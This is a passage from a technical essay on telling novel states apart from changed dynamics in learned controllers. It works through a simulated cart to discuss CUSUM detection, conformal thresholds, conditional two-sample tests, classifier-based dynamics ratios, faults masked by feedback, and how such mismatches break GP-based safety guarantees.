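These figures assume a constant shift. If the throttle stays at 0.5 after friction rises, the cart slows towards 0.83 and the residual shrinks in proportion to the speed, which adds about one step to the delay. A speed controller that opened the throttle to hold v = 1 would keep the shift at exactly one standard deviation, because the residual from extra friction is −0.1·(b − 0.5)·v and does not depend on u.

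A two-sided CUSUM can also start at h/2 instead of zero, which suits a machine coming back from repair. SigmaXL, which also sells statistical software, reports that this version detects a one-standard-deviation shift after 6.35 steps if the shift is there from the start, while the false-alarm interval drops only from 465 to 430 steps.

CUSUM accepts any score as its input. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses PEDM scores, and Danesh and Fern use the average prediction error of their ensemble. Danesh and Fern also let their models predict several steps ahead. With a horizon of Δ steps, their score compares the observation at time t with predictions made from data up to t − Δ, so the first observation after a fault already enters the comparison. Their claim that such a horizon imposes a delay of at least Δ therefore does not follow from their definition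 of the score. Longer horizons did help with slowly drifting sensors, as they had expected.

### Noise and model bias

With the settings above, detecting a 5% rise in friction, to 0.525, takes 142 steps on average. That is over a quarter of the two-sided false-alarm interval, so an alarm is weak evidence of such a small change. A smaller slack helps somewhat. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the SAS figures are 84 steps to detect the same change and 737 steps between one-sided false alarms. Whatever the settings, averaging n independent residuals reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so detecting a change half as large with the same reliability takes about four times as many steps.

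The calculation also assumes that the model of the healthy cart is exactly correct. If the model predicts speeds that are 0.0025 too high, CUSUM receives the same residuals as it would from a perfect model on a cart with b = 0.525, so it raises a false alarm every 142 steps instead of every 931. A bias of 0.005 shortens the interval to 38 steps. Overestimating the noise makes real changes harder to detect. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.02, the change to b = 0.6 shifts z by only 0.5, which the slack cancels exactly, and the sum no longer climbs steadily.

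Engineers can correct a constant bias by subtracting the healthy machine's average residual, and the CUSUM formula in OOD-RL-Bench includes such a reference value. But a learned model's bias usually varies with the state, so an average from one part of the range may be wrong in another. The bias can be very large in novel states. With the nearest-neighbour model of the towed cart, for example, a residual of fifteen noise standard deviations would set off the alarm at once.

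Model bias can hide a change as well as imitate one. Suppose the model predicts 0.005 too low at v = 1 and u = 0.5. The average residual is then +0.005 on the healthy cart and −0.005 once friction reaches 0.6. The size of the residual has the same distribution in both cases, with a mean squared error of 0.000125. A signed CUSUM centred on the healthy average would still receive a shift of one standard deviation. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that drift and a model's loss are only loosely linked in general, and that the link depends on how the class of models matches the drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) likewise calls loss-based detection unsuitable in general for monitoring.

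### Faults that leave no residual

Some faults are invisible at certain operating points even with a perfect model. Put a small payload on the cart, so that m rises from 1 to 1.25. The residual is then

0.1(u − 0.5v)(1/1.25 − 1) = −0.02(u − 0.5v)

The bracket u − 0.5v is the net force. At v = 1 and u = 0.5 it is zero, so the heavier cart holds its speed just as the lighter one did, and CUSUM could run for hours there and raise only its usual false alarms. At full throttle (u = 1), still at v = 1, the same payload shifts the residual by one standard deviation. At u = 1.5 the shift would be two standard deviations, but the training data stop at u = 1, so an error there could also come from the model's extrapolation. Accelerating from rest at full throttle also gives a shift of two standard deviations and stays within the training range.

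The next table adds a motor that has lost a tenth of its force. Entries are average residuals in noise standard deviations.

| Operating point | Friction b = 0.6 | Payload m = 1.25 | Actuator g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising, v = 1, u = 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accelerating, v = 1, u = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pulling away, v = 0, u = 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Coasting, v = 2, u = 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Each fault in the table is undetectable at one of these points, and at v = 1, u = 1 all three look the same. Control engineers call an input "exciting" if it moves the machine enough to reveal its parameters. A long stretch of cruising without prediction errors is good evidence against a friction fault but no evidence against a payload.

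A controller can deliberately add excitation, for instance by briefly opening and closing the throttle, but this disturbs the machine. The detector then has to suit the fault. With a payload, the residual is negative while the cart speeds up and positive while it slows down. If the throttle switches between 1 and 0 on every step at speeds near 1, the residuals alternate between about −1 and +1, and the sum in an ordinary CUSUM does not build up steadily. It does if the detector reverses the sign of z before adding it whenever the predicted speed change is negative.

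Hinder and colleagues include a related condition in their definition of a changed rule. A difference in outcomes at an input counts only if that input can occur both before and after the change. Under this definition, if a cart's friction has changed only above speed 3, its rule has not changed as long as the cart stays below 3.

### Setting the threshold from healthy data

The run lengths above depend on normal noise of known size. Conformal calibration replaces that assumption with a set of scores from the healthy machine. Let n be the number of these scores, and compute for each new step

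p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, then p is at or below a chosen level α with probability at most α. With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when at most nine of them are at least as high as the new score. PEDM's threshold is nearly the strictest case of this rule, because a healthy step exceeds the highest of n calibration scores with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

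The guarantee limits false alarms even when the model is inaccurate, because a bad model also produces high scores during calibration, which raises the threshold. It does not ensure that faults are detected, and more of them will be missed with the higher threshold.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* that data from dynamical systems inherently violate the independence assumption of standard tests. They estimate from the data how quickly the dependence between measurements fades and allow for it in their test. Whether residuals have this problem depends on the model. If the cart's model is exact, its residuals are pure noise and are independent even though the speeds are not. If the model's bias varies with speed, successive residuals share much of that bias. A healthy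 cart that spends more time at badly modelled speeds than it did during calibration will then raise false alarms more often than the limit allows.

A 1% false-alarm rate per step would also mean one false alarm every ten seconds on the cart. Conformal martingales address this by combining the p-values over time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes them as a fair bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The classical power martingale starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by ε·p^(ε−1), for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. The factor averages 1 when the p-values are uniform, so by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 on a healthy machine. This guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before,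 which is a stronger condition than validity one step at a time.

The stake tends to shrink during a long healthy run, so it has further to grow back when a change comes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that, for independent observations, the delay of standard methods can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy run. For standard methods that control the average interval between false alarms, the delay can grow with the square root of that interval. CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval, as in the SAS figures, but this relies on knowing the noise distribution.

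In simulations of a sharp change, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that detection took longer when the change came later. A standard conformal martingale had a median delay of 17 steps when the change came at the start and 30 when it came at step 200. A conditional version had a median delay of 11 steps for a change at the start, 24 for one at step 200 and 43 for one at step 600. For a version that restarts its betting, the corresponding delays were 12, 23 and 26 steps. All three detected the change in every run, so dropping distributional assumptions delayed detection here but did not prevent it.

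### A detector with a conformal guarantee

Prashant and colleagues built a detector for changed transitions and gave it a conformal guarantee. Its core is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network takes the current state s and the next state s' and compresses s' into a random code. A decoder network takes the code and s and reconstructs s'. The autoencoder is trained on transitions from the unaltered environment, so it should reconstruct s' accurately for common transitions and poorly for rare ones. The action is not an input because the policy is fixed, so the state determines the action. A new policy would therefore require a new detector.

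Unlike a prediction model, the encoder receives the outcome that the score is supposed to check. If the code carries enough detail, the decoder can reproduce an abnormal next state almost perfectly. Mittag and colleagues give the same warning about autoencoders in general.

Prashant and colleagues train five of these autoencoders from different random weights. They run the policy in the unaltered environment for M further steps, collect the 5M reconstruction errors and sort them from low to high. The threshold is the error at position δ·5M, so a fraction δ of these errors lie below it. The detector then raises an alarm when all five errors for a transition are at or above the threshold.

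Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ. The calibration set contains only healthy transitions, so it can determine only how often healthy transitions exceed the threshold, which is 95% of the time when δ = 0.05. Changed transitions will exceed it at least as often if the change makes the errors larger, but the calibration can't establish that assumption. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold could reduce the alarm rate to as low as 75%, because each autoencoder's error has on average a 5% chance of falling below it. This applies to healthy transitions and, under the same assumption, to changed ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true-positive rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce it. Conformal calibration normally limits false alarms instead, which would put the threshold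 near the top of the healthy errors.

Their experiments measure AUC, which does not depend on the threshold and so does not test the guarantee. They used 2,000 episodes for each of four simulated machines: 1,000 unaltered, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with random physical parameters. Some of the parameter ranges were very wide; gravity in the pendulum task was 10 in training and ranged from 0.1 to 50 in the tests.

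| Machine | Rare or highly random states | Altered parameters | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.770 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.757 |

On every machine, the detector did better with unfamiliar states than with either kind of changed dynamics. The claimed improvement of up to 17% over earlier detectors is an average over both kinds of change on LunarLander. For altered parameters alone, PEDM scored within 0.01 of the detector on Ant and slightly higher than it on Pendulum.

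Two detectors that measure a policy's uncertainty scored from 0.376 to 0.750 on altered parameters, and one of them beat the autoencoders on CartPole. The tests ran for whole episodes, so an altered machine had time to reach unfamiliar states, where such scores can change.

### Comparing two logs

An engineer could test whether p(s' | s, a) is the same in logs from before and after a suspected change, rather than check each step against a model. Statisticians call the comparison of logs conditional two-sample testing. A test of the joint distribution p(s, a, s') would not isolate a change in dynamics, because it would also reject equality when the machine had only visited different states.

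Any such test is severely limited in what it can guarantee. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, studied tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are independent. Shah and Peters proved that its power, the probability of an alarm when they are dependent, is then also at most α, for every dependent distribution and every sample size. They note that the result also applies to testing whether two conditional distributions are equal, if one of the variables records which log a step came from. Their proof assumes that this label is random, whereas an engineer usually has two logs of fixed length. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved a separate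 theorem that covers fixed lengths.

For α = 0.05, a test with a fully general false-alarm guarantee would therefore detect doubled friction at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

The cart example suggests why. Take one log with b = 0.5 and another with b = 1, both at speeds near 1. The cart may never have changed. Its friction may always have been 0.5 at some speeds and 1 at others, with those speeds differing only in the twelfth decimal place, and the second run may have happened to visit different speeds from the first. Under this explanation, p(s' | s, a) stays fixed and the entire difference is in p(s, a). No finite pair of logs can rule it out, because speed is continuous and the same value almost never occurs twice. A test that rarely raises a false alarm on such a cart must therefore usually miss a real doubling of friction.

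That cart is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary. The theorem shows that no test works without such an assumption. It does not apply if the state takes only a few values, because outcomes can then be compared in the ordinary way at each value. It also does not apply if the healthy rule is known exactly, because the healthy cart's standardised residual is then standard normal at every speed and throttle setting, and CUSUM can test for that. With a learned model, the healthy rule is extrapolated from finite data rather than known exactly.

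Hinder and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for data streams. Given enough data, a detector can find arbitrary changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, but there is no universal detector for changes in just the rule relating inputs to outcomes. In general, it is possible to tell that something about the transitions has changed, but it is hard to attribute the change to the dynamics.

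Lee and colleagues offer two methods that work under certain assumptions. The first merges the logs, labels each step with the log it came from, and applies an existing test of whether the next state is independent of the label, given the state and action. It relies on the assumptions of that test. The second reweights one log by the ratio of the two input densities, the same ratio that Shimodaira used for fitting, and then compares the joint distributions. It needs an accurate estimate of the ratio and logs that cover the same region, so it can't compare a log at speeds from 0 to 2 with one at speeds near 5.

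*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence bounds from regression, which also suit a machine whose next state depends on its earlier ones. In outline, the method fits a separate model to each log and computes an error bound around each prediction, much like the GP bound β·σ(z) for unchanging dynamics. It reports a change at any input where the two predictions differ by more than the sum of their bounds. In the earlier example with ten outcomes of 0 and ten of 1 at a single input, two separate GPs predict 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.032, so the test detects the change for any β below about 16.

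The test returns a set of state-action pairs at which the dynamics differ, which is more useful for diagnosis than a single alarm. The bounds are wide far from the data in either log, so the test detects no change there. The guarantee depends on a limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary. Massiani and colleagues say that such quantities are inaccessible in practice and that the theoretical bounds are often too cautious. For practical use, they estimate the thresholds by resampling the data, which they call a heuristic.

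## When the two kinds of mismatch mix, and how to tell them apart

The cart examples so far mostly kept the speed and throttle fixed while one property of the cart changed. On a real machine, a fault soon changes the states the machine reaches, and the controller reacts. A warning signal can then respond late, for an indirect reason, or not at all.

### Faults that carry the machine into new states

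Suppose the cart is running at full throttle at its top speed of 2 when its friction drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The cart speeds up until motor and friction balance again at speed 4. The table tracks the cart as it speeds up, with values averaged over the noise.

| Steps since the change | Speed | Distance to training data | Residual, linear model | Residual, nearest-neighbour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
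| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 12 | 2.52 | 0.52 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 28 | 3.02 | 1.02 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 3.84 | 1.84 | 0.096 | 0.004 |

The first residual is already five times the noise. Distance starts at zero and grows only as the cart gains speed, so an alarm set at a distance of 0.5 sounds 12 steps late. It would also sound for a healthy cart towed to speed 2.52. If friction had doubled instead, the cart would have slowed from 2 to 1, speeds that the training data cover, and the distance alarm would never have sounded.

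The nearest-neighbour residual shrinks as the cart approaches speed 4. The model predicts no change in speed there, and the forces on the cart balance again, so the prediction is correct by coincidence. Detectors switched on at this point would show a large distance and almost no residual.

This drift also affects how researchers score detectors. In a matched-time comparison, Mittag and colleagues compare each step after a fault with the same time step of a fault-free run that has the same random seed. The two runs are in different states by then, so the comparison deliberately includes the later consequences of the fault. Over the hundred steps in the table, distance to the training data would get a matched-time AUROC close to 1, although it cannot distinguish the two runs on the first step. For this reason, a state-density score did best on Mittag and colleagues' stuck-actuator fault, and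 they warn against reading the result as a diagnosis of the actuator.

### Feedback that hides a fault in the state

If friction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while a speed controller holds the cart at v = 1, the throttle settles at u = 0.7 instead of 0.5, because the motor has to balance the extra friction. The speed is still 1, so a score computed from speed alone does not change.

Whether the pair (1, 0.7) is familiar depends on the training data. If the data cover every throttle setting at every speed, the distance is still zero. But if they come from the same controller on the healthy cart, the throttle is always close to half the speed. Speed 1 and throttle 0.7 both occurred often, but never together, because the controller used throttle 0.7 at speed 1.4. The nearest training pair is about 0.18 away, so a score computed from both state and action can rise.

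This requires a controller with memory. A policy that bases the throttle only on the current speed will choose the same throttle at v = 1 before and after the fault, so the speed-throttle pair can be new only if the speed is new. Many industrial controllers add up past errors, and that sum can raise the throttle to 0.7 with no lasting error in speed.

The controller can compensate for friction only up to b = 1, where it needs full throttle to hold v = 1. Any further friction slows the cart down, but until then the speed doesn't reveal the change. *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* describes the same problem in aircraft and industrial plants, where the consequences include late detection, loss of control and wasted fuel. For example, an autopilot can hide a fault this way by compensating for ice on the wings.

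Some imitation learning methods copy the states that an expert visits and let the actions differ, on the assumption that good behaviour leads to similar states under different dynamics. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption fails when a change in dynamics makes some states unreachable. In the paper's grid example, moving a block of lava closes off a cell on the best route, so the best policy has to visit different cells. For the cart, speed 1 also becomes unreachable once b exceeds 1. The paper's method therefore imitates only states that are reachable under all the dynamics considered.

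Even with the controller running, the fault shows up in the residual of a good dynamics model, because the model takes the throttle as an input. At v = 1 and u = 0.7, the model predicts 1.02 but the cart stays at 1.00, so the residual is two noise standard deviations on every step.

But if the controller also produced the training data, the model may learn the wrong rule. In logs of only steady cruising, the throttle is always half the speed, so the rule "the speed stays the same" fits as well as the true one. A model that had learned this rule would have a residual of −0.02 when friction first rose. As the controller opened the throttle, the residual would shrink to zero, but the model's predictions for any other throttle setting would still be wrong. The unfamiliar pair of speed and throttle would then be the only lasting evidence of the fault.

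Engineers have long dealt with this problem when estimating models from closed-loop data, which is recorded while a controller is running. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives the example of a process with gain A and time constant τ under a controller with gain K. Experiments on the closed loop determine τ but cannot separate A from K. Someone who knows K can also find A, provided that something outside the loop varies. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), on models of electrical loads, states that identification is not feasible with constant feedback and no external disturbance.

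### Is the distinction an artefact of the chosen inputs?

In the earlier cart example, an unfamiliar payload became a novel state once the model took the cart's mass as an input. Friction can also be an input, even if no sensor measures it.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, studied families of similar tasks, such as swinging bats of different weights. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Their version has a single transition rule p(s' | s, a, θ) for the whole family, and a vector θ of hidden parameters that differs from one task to the next. The change in each part of the state is a weighted sum of functions that all the tasks share, and the weights play the role of θ. The cart has this form:

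v' − v = w₁·u + w₂·v + noise, where w₁ = 0.1g/m and w₂ = −0.1b/m

They tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They learned the shared functions from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then estimated the weights for each test combination from 50 steps. The method predicted changes in the pole's angular velocity with a mean squared error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A single GP that pooled all the data had an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and a GP fitted to the 50 steps alone had 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. For changes in position and angle, which don't depend on the pole's mass or length, the method did about as well as the pooled GP.

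A context-conditioned model does this more directly by taking recent transitions as an extra input. One transition of the cart at v = 1 determines its friction with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sixteen reduce this to 0.025. A legged robot that adapts to new ground from its recent history relies on the same principle. In *MOBODY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a cruder context, the label of the dataset that a step came from. Their model encodes actions with separate networks for the original and changed environments and shares the rest. They warn that simply merging the two datasets can bias a model towards the original dynamics. In the benchmark setting they follow, the original dataset is 200 times larger.

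These models support an argument that the distinction between novel states and changed dynamics is an artefact. Friction and mass are physical quantities, just as speed is. If θ stands for all of them, the chain rule gives

p(s, a, θ, s') = p(s, a, θ) · p(s' | s, a, θ)

and the laws of mechanics fix the last factor. Oiled bearings or a weak motor change only θ, so every fault is a covariate shift in a longer list of inputs. On this view, "changed dynamics" is a name for variables that the engineer left out. A model with a long enough history may not even need extra sensors to include them.

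The argument is correct as physics, but renaming the fault does not help to detect it. The proof that an input-only score has an AUROC of 0.5 applies to any list of inputs. A history carries information about θ only because it contains outcomes. On the first step after a fault, the whole history still comes from the healthy machine, so a score computed from history, state and action again has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The score can respond one step later, when the history includes the first outcome from the changed machine. So for any fixed list of inputs, the distinction still determines which signals can work.

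Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that θ stays fixed during a task and that the agent knows when it has changed, so they don't address the detection problem. Without that knowledge, their method keeps adding new transitions to its estimate of the old θ and, like the refitted GP, becomes more confident even when the outcomes conflict. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) drops the fixed-θ assumption from the definition and lets the hidden parameter evolve during an episode under its own transition rule, so the learner has to track it.

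Changed dynamics can also affect a model that infers the dynamics from recent history. Such a context-conditioned model might be trained on carts with friction between 0.3 and 0.8, all with healthy motors. While a cart with a weak motor, g = 0.8, cruises at v = 1 and u = 0.5, its transitions look exactly like those of a healthy cart with friction 0.6. The model infers friction 0.6 and predicts well. At full throttle, it then predicts a next velocity of 1.04, but the cart averages 1.03. The history and the state-action pair are both familiar, but the rule that links them to the next state has changed.

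### Reading novelty and residual together

A residual and a novelty score, such as distance to the training data, are more informative together than either is alone.

| | Low novelty | High novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **Small residual** | No sign of a mismatch at this operating point | The model extrapolates well here, or is correct by coincidence |
| **Large residual** | Probably changed dynamics | Ambiguous |

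A large residual at a familiar pair suggests changed dynamics because the model had enough data there to learn the old rule. But the model may also fit poorly in that region, or a sensor may be faulty. If the fit is poor, healthy steps held out from training will show similar residuals there. If the cart's speed sensor suddenly starts to read 0.1 too high while the cart cruises at v = 1, the first residual is ten noise standard deviations, but the later ones are only half a standard deviation. Extra friction instead produces about the same residual on every step at that speed.

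At a novel pair, a large residual can come from the model's extrapolation or from a change in the machine. For example, the cart whose governor cuts the motor above speed 3 slows from 5 to 4.75 at full throttle instead of the predicted 4.85, although its dynamics have not changed. A cart without a governor would also slow to exactly 4.75 if its friction had risen to 0.7. More steps at this speed and throttle would not distinguish the two causes, because both produce the same result.

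The order in which the signals rise can resolve some of these cases. When the bearings were oiled, the residual rose while the cart was still at a familiar speed, which points to a change in the machine. If distance rises first, a later rise in the residual could have either cause. This is a reason to record the steps just before and after the first alarm, since drift may already have made later steps ambiguous.

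### Estimating the change in the dynamics with two classifiers

A pair of classifiers can separate a change in the dynamics from a change in the states visited, given one log from before the suspected change and one from after it. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, called domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers (DARC), to train a policy in one environment, such as a simulator, for use in another with different dynamics.

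Label each step "old" or "new" according to its log. The first classifier receives s, a and s' and estimates the probability that the step is new. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

P(new | s, a, s') / P(old | s, a, s') = [p_new(s' | s, a) / p_old(s' | s, a)] · [p_new(s, a) / p_old(s, a)] · [P(new) / P(old)]

The first ratio on the right is the change in the dynamics. The second is the change in how often the machine visits the pair, and the third is the relative size of the logs. A second classifier receives only s and a, and its odds are

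P(new | s, a) / P(old | s, a) = [p_new(s, a) / p_old(s, a)] · [P(new) / P(old)]

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels everything except the dynamics. In logarithms,

log [p_new(s' | s, a) / p_old(s' | s, a)] = log-odds of the first classifier − log-odds of the second

Neither classifier has to predict the next state. The difference between their outputs measures how much the next state helps identify where a step came from, beyond what the state and action already show.

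In this example, two cart logs have equal length, friction is 0.5 in the old log and 0.7 in the new one, and the pair v = 1, u = 0.5 appears three times as often in the new log. The second classifier should then output 0.75 for that pair, which is a log-odds of 1.1. If the next speed is 0.98, that outcome is 7.4 times as probable under the new friction as under the old, so the first classifier should output about 0.96, a log-odds of 3.1. The difference is 2.0, the logarithm of 7.4. If friction had not changed, both classifiers would output 0.75 and the difference would be zero. The first classifier's output would still be above 0.5, but only because the pair is more common in the new log.

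Eysenbach and colleagues add this difference to the reward while the policy trains in the old environment, which penalises transitions that are improbable in the new one. In three of their simulated tests, a robot joint that worked in the old environment was broken in the new one. In one of these, when they left out the correction for the first 100,000 training steps, the difference steadily fell, which suggests the policy was learning to use the joint that would be broken. In another test they removed the second classifier, and performance dropped considerably.

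Detecting changed dynamics can also require knowing the action. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell and collected data with a policy that chose actions at random. The distribution of the next cell given the current one was therefore the same in both environments. An earlier method whose classifier does not receive the action failed in every trial, while DARC succeeded in 80%. The autoencoder detector of Prashant and colleagues also omits the action, so it could miss such a change when the policy is random.

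Other work on reinforcement learning separates the same two factors. *OMPO* (2024) notes that comparing state-action distributions is enough to correct for a change of policy, but that if the dynamics change too, the comparison must include the next state. In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) write the probability ratio of a whole trajectory as a product of dynamics ratios and policy ratios, and estimate the dynamics part with a single classifier on (s, a, s'). By the equations above, the classifier's odds equal the dynamics ratio only if the two equally large datasets contain each state-action pair equally often. Luo and colleagues say their main limitation is that inaccurate classifiers make training unstable.

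DARC's classifiers can overfit because the new environment usually supplies few transitions, and Eysenbach and colleagues had to add noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent this. DARC also requires the old dynamics to be sufficiently random. Without noise, the cart at v = 1 would never have the same next speed under friction 0.5 as under 0.7, so the ratio would always be zero or infinite.

### Comparing only where both logs have data

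The two-classifier estimate also fails where only one log has data. If the new log has steps at speed 5 and the old log has none, both classifiers should output 1 there. Both log-odds are then infinite and their difference is undefined, but trained networks would still give finite values. Outputs of 0.9999 and 0.999, for example, differ by 2.3 in log-odds, which would normally mean that the outcome was ten times as probable under the new dynamics. Here the difference would depend only on how the two networks happened to extrapolate.

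A better classifier would not fix this. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) points out that if an input never occurs in one sample's distribution, the conditional distribution of the output given that input can be defined arbitrarily for that sample. The test therefore assumes that the two input distributions cover the same region. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption. The old log is consistent with a cart that has a governor and with one that doesn't, so it cannot show whether the rule at speed 5 has changed.

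Massiani and colleagues give a minimal example with two possible inputs and data at only one of them. If the outcomes at the two inputs can differ freely, a test should never report a change at the input without data, so it will miss any real change there. Detecting such a change requires an assumption that links the two inputs. For the cart, we might assume that the rule is linear in speed and throttle, which would rule out the governor and leave the rise in friction as an explanation.

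One can restrict the comparison to pairs that appear reasonably often in both logs, using the second classifier to find them. If the logs are of equal length, keeping only steps where the classifier's output is between 0.1 and 0.9 means that no remaining pair is more than nine times as common in one log as in the other. Changes elsewhere remain untested, so a report of "no change" should include the range of speeds and throttle settings it covers.

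A change may also affect only a small part of the shared region. Massiani and colleagues simulated this case by making two functions differ only where data were rare. Their input-by-input test detected the difference more often than the 2020 conformal test, which combines all the data into one statistic, even though they gave the conformal test the true input densities.

The surest way to tell the two apart is to collect new data in states the logs already cover. If the cart slows from speed 5 to 4.75, the operator can bring it back to v = 1 and set the throttle to 0.5. If a governor is the only cause, the cart holds its speed. If friction is now 0.7, the cart slows by 0.02 per step at first, which a CUSUM detects within a few steps.

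### Telling friction from a weak actuator

Once the evidence points to changed dynamics, a repair crew needs to know what has changed. Suppose either friction has risen to 0.6 or the actuator gain has dropped to 0.8. At v = 1, the extra friction gives a residual of −0.01 at any throttle setting u, while the weak actuator gives a residual of −0.02u.

| Throttle at v = 1 | Friction b = 0.6 | Actuator gain g = 0.8 |
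|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

At u = 0.5 the two faults give identical residuals, so more data from this operating point can't separate them. At u = 1.5 the residuals differ by two noise standard deviations. About four steps near v = 1 would put them four standard errors apart, but u = 1.5 is beyond the training data.

A safer test alternates the throttle between 0 and 1, which keeps the cart near speed 1 and inside the training range. The friction fault then gives a residual of −0.01 on every step, while the actuator fault gives residuals that alternate between 0 and −0.02. Both average −0.01, so a detector that only adds up residuals cannot tell the faults apart. Comparing the residuals at the two throttle settings separates them by four standard errors after about 16 steps.

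In simulations of other systems, the choice of input matters just as much. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tested a single fault under many constant inputs. Some inputs exposed the fault in one step, while others needed at least 42. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) simulated a system under feedback control and found that the correct model could not be identified reliably from normal operation. With a small added input, whose energy the user can limit, its method identified the correct model after 400 steps.

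The general formula for the cart's residual shows how far such tests can go:

residual = 0.1[(g/m − 1)·u − (b/m − 0.5)·v] + noise

To determine the two unknowns, g/m and b/m, the data must include at least two different ratios of throttle to speed. Steady cruising on the healthy cart always has u = 0.5v, so it determines only one combination of the two. Even with varied data, mass, friction and gain can't be determined separately, because they affect the motion only through g/m and b/m. For example, a payload that raises m to 1.25 has the same effect, at every speed and throttle setting, as a gain of 0.8 together with a friction of 0.4, so someone would have to weigh the cart to tell which had occurred.

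## What each kind of mismatch does to a safety guarantee

Many learning-based controllers come with a proof that the machine will stay safe, which usually starts from a bound on the model's error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, relies on the GP bound for unchanging dynamics, a band of ±β·σ(s, a) around the predicted mean.

The controller permits an action only if it would keep every system in this band within a safe set. For a cart approaching a wall, the safe set contains the positions and speeds from which it can still stop in time. If the real cart is in the band, it is safe too.

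At a novel state, σ grows, so the band includes more possible carts and the controller permits fewer actions. When the dynamics change at a familiar state, σ stays small, so the controller permits the same actions as before, even though the real cart may now lie outside the band.

### A stopping distance that fails after friction falls

The following calculation makes these assumptions:

- Speed is in metres per second, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the cart moves 0.1·v metres per step.
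- The cart has no brake or reverse gear, so it can slow down only by closing the throttle.
- Mass and actuator gain keep their training values. The sensors are exact, and there is no noise during the stop.
- The model is linear in v and u, like the cart. Its training data are a thousand steps spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 2 and throttle settings from 0 to 1.
- β is 3, and the resulting band contains the healthy cart.

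With the throttle closed, each step multiplies the speed by 1 − 0.1b. The distances covered in each step form a geometric series that sums to v/b. A healthy cart with b = 0.5 therefore coasts 4 metres from speed 2.

The training data determine b with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the band covers friction from 0.488 to 0.512. A cart with the lowest friction in the band takes 2/0.488 = 4.10 metres to stop, so the controller closes the throttle when the wall is 4.10 metres away. The healthy cart then stops 10 centimetres short of the wall.

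If friction falls to 0.25 just as the throttle closes, the cart needs 8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at almost 1 metre per second. The training data covered every speed on the way with the throttle closed, so σ is the same as it would be if friction had not changed. The probability attached to the bound allows for unlucky noise in the training data, but not for the chance that the cart changes.

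The residual reveals the fault after one step, when the model predicts that the cart's speed will be 1.90 and its actual speed is 1.95, an error of five noise standard deviations. But the throttle is already closed, so the controller has no stronger action left. An emergency brake that adds friction could still prevent the crash if it acted soon enough.

| Steps before the brake acts | Speed | Distance to the wall | Total friction that stops the cart in time |
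|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 3.90 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 2.31 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.31 |

A slow detector therefore requires a stronger brake.

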